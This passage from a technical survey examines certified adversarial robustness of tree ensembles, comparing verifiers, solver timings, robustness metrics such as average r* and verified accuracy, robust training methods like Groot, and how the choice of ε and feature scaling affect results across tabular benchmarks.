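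In the three-tree example, let the input (0.5, 0.5) be a rejected applicant who can change the features by at most 0.45 in total. The certifier commits to x1 ≤ 0.4 in tree A and adds +2. Tree B can then only give −3. If tree C first tests x2 ≤ 0.6, the better branch is x2 > 0.6, whose lowest leaf is +0.5. The total is −0.5, so the certifier proves nothing. But the applicant could get a score of +1 by lowering x1 to 0.4 and raising x2 to just above 0.8, a total change of slightly more than 0.4. Committing two levels deep in each tree would find this change. Hossain and colleagues use one level by default because deeper commitments leave smaller boxes and fewer choices in later trees.

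CERBO's certifier is therefore sound but incomplete. On XGBoost and LightGBM models trained without recourse in mind, it certified 0.1% to 23% of rejected people, depending on the dataset and budget. A heuristic search took 41.6 milliseconds and found valid changes for 9% to 73%. On models trained with CERBO, an exact check of a sample found that 79% of rejected people had recourse. The search found it for 77% and the certifier for 57%. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend the search for deployed models. They use the certifier mainly during training, to show after each tree how many people have guaranteed recourse.

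### Better solvers narrow the gap

Specialised verifiers have a smaller lead over the exact program than the first comparisons suggested. The table compares the 2019 results of Chen and colleagues with the 2021 results of Devos and colleagues. The speed-up is how many times faster the multi-level method was than the exact program.

| Dataset | Exact, 2019 | Exact, 2021 | Multi-level speed-up, 2019 | Multi-level speed-up, 2021 |
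|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 355 s | 37.3 s | 105 | 13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,150 s | 85.2 s | 97 | 337 |
| HIGGS | 68 min | 44 min | 3,163 | 922 |
| ijcnn1 | 4.64 s | 9.31 s | 46 | 3 |
| MNIST | 367 s | 30.2 s | 71 | 7 |
| webspam | 47.2 s | 36.2 s | 117 | 31 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 23.0 s | 0.66 s | 39 | 9 |

Devos and colleagues credit the faster exact times to recent solvers such as Gurobi 9.1.1, the version they used. Better solvers can simplify a program before the search, tighten its relaxation and choose better variables to split on, without changing the formulation. But the two studies also used different models and machines, so the table doesn't isolate the solver's contribution. The gap between the exact program and merging widened on Fashion-MNIST. It narrowed on ijcnn1, but only because merging took 28 times as long as before, while the exact program took twice as long in 2021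 despite the newer solver.

Exact checks can also be practical with a free solver. Hossain and colleagues used SCIP to check whether 35,009 rejected people had recourse on models with 100 trees of depth 8, and only one check reached the 20-second limit. In their timing runs, the exact program took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds per person. The datasets had only 13 to 23 features, and most people had recourse, so SCIP usually had to find one suitable change rather than prove that none existed.

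## Certified robustness on tabular benchmarks

Researchers usually summarise a model's robustness on a dataset with either the average r* over a sample of inputs or the verified accuracy at a fixed ε. Both depend on the same distances, but they can give very different impressions of a model.

### Two summaries of the same distances

Take four inputs to the three-tree ensemble, and suppose it classifies all of them correctly.

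| Input | Score | r* |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −6 | 0.3 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | −2 | 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.75) | −4.5 | 0.1 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | +1 | 0.1 |

The average r* is 0.2. Verified accuracy is 100% at ε = 0.05, 50% at ε = 0.2 and 0% at ε = 0.35. To see how the two figures are related, let S(ε) be the share of inputs whose r* is greater than ε. Then

$$\text{average } r^* = \int_0^\infty S(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

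If all inputs are correctly classified, verified accuracy is the height of this curve at a given ε, and the average r* is the area under the curve.

A few very robust inputs can dominate the average r*. If r* is 0.001 for 90 inputs and 0.5 for another ten, the average is about 0.05, but a change of 0.002 can flip 90 of the 100 predictions.

A different weakness of verified accuracy is that the ranking of two models can depend on ε. Calzavara and colleagues verified two ordinary random forests on the malware data. At ε = 0.005, the forest with 101 trees of depth 6 had a verified accuracy of 88%, compared with 85% for the one with 25 trees of depth 4. At ε = 0.015, the smaller forest was ahead, 83% to 78%. A useless model can also score well. About 70% of the webspam data belongs to one class, so a model that always predicts that class has a verified accuracy of 70% at every ε.

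The average also limits how high verified accuracy can be. Distances are never negative, so by Markov's inequality, at most a fraction (average r*)/ε of the inputs can have r* ≥ ε. We can therefore draw some conclusions about verified accuracy from papers that report only averages.

### Boosted trees with and without robust training

In 2019, Chen and colleagues published exact averages for boosted trees trained in the standard way and for boosted trees trained to resist perturbations. All features range from 0 to 1. The last column gives the bound from Markov's inequality for the robustly trained models, at the ε used in training.

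| Dataset | Standard: r* | Robust: r* | Standard: accuracy | Robust: accuracy | Training ε | Largest possible share robust at training ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.210 | 0.400 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.3 | 100% |
| diabetes | 0.049 | 0.112 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.2 | 56% |
| ijcnn1 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.1 | 36% |
| covtype | 0.028 | 0.046 | 87.7% | 84.7% | 0.2 | 23% |
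| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 0.0084 | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.05 | 17% |
| webspam | 0.00076 | 0.015 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.05 | 30% |

Robust training increased the average r* on every dataset, but the size of the increase varied widely. On webspam, it rose about twentyfold, while accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. On ijcnn1, it rose by only a fifth, and accuracy fell by 2.1 points. Accuracy fell most on HIGGS, by 5.1 points, and an average change of less than 1% of each feature's range was still enough to flip a prediction.

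Training against a given ε does not guarantee robustness to changes of that size. On every dataset in the table except breast-cancer, the robustly trained model's average r* is smaller than its training ε. On HIGGS, at most 17% of the inputs used to compute the average can be robust to changes of size 0.05.

The covtype and HIGGS averages come from only 50 inputs each. Chen and colleagues describe the other averages as covering 500 inputs, but the breast-cancer and diabetes test sets have only 137 and 154 records, so those averages must either cover fewer inputs or include training data. The apparent accuracy gain on each of these two datasets amounts to two test records. On breast-cancer, the robustly trained trees were also deeper (8 levels instead of 6), so the training method was not the only difference.

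### How robust training chooses splits

An ordinary training algorithm tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the classes, even if many records lie close to it. An adversary can push any record within ε of the threshold to the other side. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced the training method that Chen and colleagues used, which therefore scores each threshold by its worst case. With n records within reach, there are 2^n ways to place them, so for boosted trees the algorithm checks only four: leave them all where they are, move them all left, move them all right, or swap the two sides. It gives each threshold the lowest of its four scores, then picks the threshold with the highest result. This favours thresholds with few records nearby. But the four cases only approximate the worst case, and the algorithm considers one split at a time,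 so it does not guarantee that the finished ensemble is robust.

Groot, from *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), finds the exact worst case of a common score, the Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the classes are. The calculation is simplest when only malicious records can move. Suppose a threshold has L₀ harmless records on its left and R₀ on its right. There are also L₁ and R₁ malicious records that cannot cross it, and I₁ that can. The adversary does the most damage by placing

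$$x' = \frac{L_0R_1 + L_0I_1 - L_1R_0}{L_0+R_0}$$

of the movable records on the left, rounded up or down. This number makes the ratio of malicious to harmless records the same on both sides, so the split no longer separates the classes at all. For example, let a split put 30 harmless and 5 malicious records on the left, and 10 harmless and 25 malicious records on the right. If 20 of the malicious records on the right are within reach of the threshold, x′ is 17.5. Moving 17 or 18 of them makes an apparently good split almost worthless.

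*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes a third method, Treant, as more flexible but slower. Treant lets users describe the attacker with rules and works with many loss functions, but it must run an iterative solver for every split.

### High accuracy, low robustness: the Sensorless data

In 2020, Ranzato and Zanella published some of the clearest evidence that accuracy on tabular data does not imply robustness. The table shows some of their results on the Sensorless motor data, where each measurement could change by up to 1% of its range.

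| Model | Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 20 | 5 | 89.8% | 27.7% |
| Forest | 20 | 10 | 99.6% | 22.9% |
| Forest | 20 | 20 | 99.8% | 17.9% |
| Forest | 35 | 5 | 89.8% | 34.4% |
| Forest | 35 | 10 | 99.7% | 26.2% |
| Forest | 35 | 20 | 99.9% | 21.4% |
| Boosted | 15 | 5 | 97.0% | 18.9% |
| Boosted | 15 | 6 | 98.0% | 29.5% |
| Boosted | 15 | 7 | 98.1% | 17.3% |
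| Boosted | 30 | 5 | 98.4% | 13.6% |
| Boosted | 30 | 6 | 98.9% | 20.1% |
| Boosted | 30 | 7 | 99.1% | 13.7% |

The forest with 20 trees of depth 20 classified 99.8% of the inputs correctly, but its prediction was stable for only 17.9%. The most accurate boosted model classified 99.1% correctly and was both correct and robust on 13.7%. Because these results are exact, each remaining correct prediction has a real counterexample.

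Ranzato and Zanella conclude that forests are more stable than boosted trees on this dataset. That holds for boosted trees of depth 5 and 7, but not for depth 6. A boosted model with 20 trees of depth 6 had 98.5% accuracy and 29.0% verified accuracy, and its verified accuracy was higher than that of any forest with accuracy above 99%. Ranzato and Zanella report but do not explain the peak at depth 6. At depths 5 and 7, verified accuracy was about a third to a half lower, while accuracy barely changed, so something other than depth may have differed between these models.

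### Depth and number of trees

Studies agree more about how the number of trees affects robustness than about how their depth does. Adding trees made forests more robust on Sensorless and in VoTE's vehicle-collision tests, but it made boosted models less robust on Sensorless and in VeriGB's house-price tests. Gerlach and colleagues found that adding trees to a forest had little or no effect once it had enough of them.

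A likely reason is that a forest averages trees that all come from the same random procedure, so once it has many trees, adding more hardly changes the average. Boosting has no such limit, because each new tree adds thresholds fitted to the remaining errors. But this can't be the whole explanation, since adding trees made VeriGB's shallow digit models more robust.

Results conflict on how depth affects robustness. Deeper forests were less robust on Sensorless, but Silva's digit forests became more robust as depth increased to 25. Gerlach and colleagues measured the ε at which an adversary can change a tenth of a forest's correct predictions. This ε tended to shrink with depth on the census, credit and payment-fraud data, but showed no clear pattern on Ionosphere, which has only 351 records. They suggest that small trees can learn everything useful from so few records, so further splits make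 little difference.

The studies' measures also depend on different parts of the distribution of r*. The ε that Gerlach and colleagues measure is the tenth percentile of r* among correct predictions, so it depends on the most fragile inputs. On Sensorless, 65% to 86% of the inputs fail at the chosen ε, so verified accuracy there depends on the most robust inputs. Greater depth could affect these two groups differently.

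### Why figures from different papers do not compare

In their 2021 comparison, Devos and colleagues recomputed the exact average r* for newly trained models of the same size as Chen and colleagues' models.

| Dataset | Average r*, 2019 | Average r*, 2021 | 2021 ÷ 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 0.028 | 0.00796 | 0.28 |
| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 0.00183 | 0.65 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.030 | 0.0212 | 0.71 |
| webspam | 0.00076 | 0.00119 | 1.57 |

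Both columns are correct. Both studies used the exact mixed-integer program, so the differences come from the models and the inputs, not from loose bounds. Devos and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each new tree contributes to the score. Changing the learning rate changes the leaf values and the errors that later trees try to correct, which in turn changes those trees' thresholds.

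The datasets may have differed too. Chen and colleagues used all seven forest types in covtype and a version of HIGGS with 28 features and more than ten million training records. In the 2020 version of their paper, Devos and colleagues turned covtype into a balanced two-class problem and used a version of HIGGS with 33 features and 250,000 records. If they kept these choices in 2021, two rows of the table compare results on different tasks.

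In the 2019 study, robust training increased the average r* on ijcnn1 by 20%. Comparing the robust model's 0.036 from one paper with the ordinary model's 0.0212 from the other would give an increase of 70%. This figure is misleading because retraining an ordinary model changed the average r* by more than robust training did in 2019.

Definitions also vary. Ranzato and Zanella call verified accuracy "robustness" and report it separately from stability. Gerlach and colleagues use the term "adversarial accuracy" and define it without requiring a correct prediction. But their method compares it with ordinary accuracy, which it never exceeds in their results, so they probably mean verified accuracy.

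### Choosing ε from the data

Most papers set ε by convention. Calzavara and colleagues chose much smaller values for webspam than for their other datasets, partly to match earlier work and partly because the same ε would have made every webspam model look unusable. In July 2025, Gerlach and colleagues proposed an automatic method. They define an adversary's success rate as

$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\text{verified accuracy at } \varepsilon}{\text{accuracy}}$$

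and look for the ε at which η is 10%. For a forest with an accuracy of 80%, this is the ε at which verified accuracy falls to 72%.

The search starts with a guessed distance and checks which test inputs have a counterexample at that distance. It then uses the success rate to make a better guess, and repeats this until the rate is close to the target. For each input, it stores the closest counterexample found so far, so it doesn't need to check that input again at larger distances. The number of trees has little effect on the result, so a forest with fewer trees could make the search faster, but its trees would need to be about as deep as those of the final model.

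Gerlach and colleagues chose a low target because detectors are likely to catch large perturbations. They cite detection rates of up to 98% on tabular data. The method's ε values, averaged over ten repetitions, differed by a factor of up to about 400 between datasets: 0.06 for German credit data, 0.05 for wine, 0.04 for Ionosphere, 0.007 for Microsoft malware data, 0.0033 for census income and 0.000152 for payment fraud.

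They then trained several kinds of ensemble, tuned each for both accuracy and verified accuracy, and checked them with the exact program. The table gives accuracy followed by verified accuracy at the chosen ε. Each figure is the median of repeated runs, usually seven.

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Ordinary boosted | Groot forest | Robust Boost | Robust Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 97 / 86% | 93 / 84% | 97 / 86% | 94 / 83% | 95 / 87% |
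| Ionosphere | 92 / 83% | 85 / 80% | 94 / 92% | 92 / 90% | 91 / 80% |
| German credit | 73 / 70% | 69 / 66% | 70 / 69% | 73 / 72% | 73 / 70% |
| Census income | 85 / 84% | 81 / 81% | 85 / 84% | 85 / 85% | 85 / 85% |
| Malware | 58 / 41% | 56 / 45% | 59 / 58% | 60 / 60% | 59 / 46% |
| Payment fraud | 77 / 10% | 76 / 3% | 77 / 76% | 78 / 78% | 74 / 41% |

These results are much more recent than the radii from 2019 and 2021. They look far better than the Sensorless results partly because each ε was chosen so that an ordinary forest would lose only about a tenth of its correct predictions. High verified accuracy at that ε therefore does not show that models for the dataset are robust in any absolute sense. Comparing training methods on the same dataset is more informative. Groot and Robust Boost (Andriushchenko and Hein's method) clearly helped on malware and payment fraud, and made little difference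 on census income, where ordinary models were already robust at the chosen ε.

The ordinary forests often missed the 10% target. They lost 1% of their correct predictions on census income, 29% on malware and 87% on payment fraud. Tuning for robustness may explain the small loss on census income, but not the large loss on payment fraud, which the paper does not explain. One possible cause is a column with evenly spaced values. Forest thresholds usually lie halfway between neighbouring values, so an adversary could cross many of them at once when ε reaches half a step. The adversary's success rate would then jump from below 10% to far above it, and the search would settle at that ε. This would also explain why the chosen ε varied by only about 2% between repetitions.

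Robust Trees, the boosted method that Chen and colleagues used in 2019, had mixed results in Gerlach and colleagues' experiments. Compared with ordinary boosted trees, it raised verified accuracy from 3% to 41% on payment fraud and by three or four points on three other datasets, but hardly at all on malware and Ionosphere. Gerlach and colleagues nevertheless write that it did not improve robustness and that they don't know why.

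There are other reasons to be cautious about some of these numbers. The wine test set has about 36 records, so each record accounts for almost three percentage points. The malware data has two classes, so always predicting the more common one gives at least 50% accuracy, and an accuracy of 60% is at most ten points better than that. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can become more robust simply by predicting the majority class more often.

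### What an equal ε means for different columns

Chen and colleagues scaled the features to make perturbations on different datasets comparable. But a change of 1% of a feature's range can be trivial for one feature and very large for another.

The problem is clearest in skewed columns. Suppose the loan amounts in a dataset go up to about 50,000, except for one of 1,000,000. An ε of 0.01 then lets every loan change by up to 10,000. Without that one record, the limit would be about 500. The webspam features are similarly skewed, with most values close to 0, which probably partly explains why the average r* on that dataset is so small.

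Rescaling a column can also change r* without changing the model. A tree only tests whether a value is above or below a threshold, so taking the square root of a column and all its thresholds leaves every prediction the same. But if a value is 0.0001 and the nearest threshold is 0.0004, the distance between them grows from 0.0003 to 0.01. The certified radius could become about 33 times larger, even though the possible attacks are the same.

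A verifier that treats whole-number columns as real-valued also checks impossible inputs. Suppose age ranges from 20 to 80, is scaled to [0, 1], and has a split threshold at 35.5. A change of just over 0.0083 in the scaled feature moves a 35-year-old across the threshold, but the next possible age, 36, is 0.0167 away. Certificates are still sound because the region checked includes every valid record within ε. However, the certified radius may be about half of what it could be, and a counterexample may have an impossible age, such as 35.6.

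For yes/no columns, the error goes in the other direction. With values of 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5, no ε below 0.5 can change the outcome of the split. A certificate at ε = 0.05 therefore treats all such columns as fixed, even if an adversary could easily change them, for instance by ticking a different box on a form.

For columns with several categories, the changes a perturbation can make depend on the encoding. Gerlach and colleagues number the categories, which makes some of them neighbours arbitrarily. If a scaled column has k categories, neighbours are 1/(k − 1) apart, and a threshold halfway between them is 1/(2(k − 1)) from each. At the German credit ε of 0.06, an adversary could cross such a threshold only in columns with at least ten categories, and could not jump to a distant category. Gerlach and colleagues acknowledge that this encoding distorts distances and suggest trying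 other distance measures.

Researchers who study attacks have begun to account for column types. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) tested a CatBoost model on 1,000 records with features such as the number of bytes sent, which must be a whole number, and the protocol, which must be a valid category. Attacks that ignored these rules produced records further from the originals. A2PM performed best among the attacks that followed them. Because these results come from attacks, they do not certify robustness.

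Certificates could reflect such differences if the region had a separate limit for each column. Every box-based verifier already accepts such a region, and Groot can train against one. A developer could base the limit for a sensor reading on its measurement error and set the limit for an applicant's date of birth to zero. If an adversary can change a categorical column freely, the region would have to include every category, and a verifier may then certify far fewer predictions.
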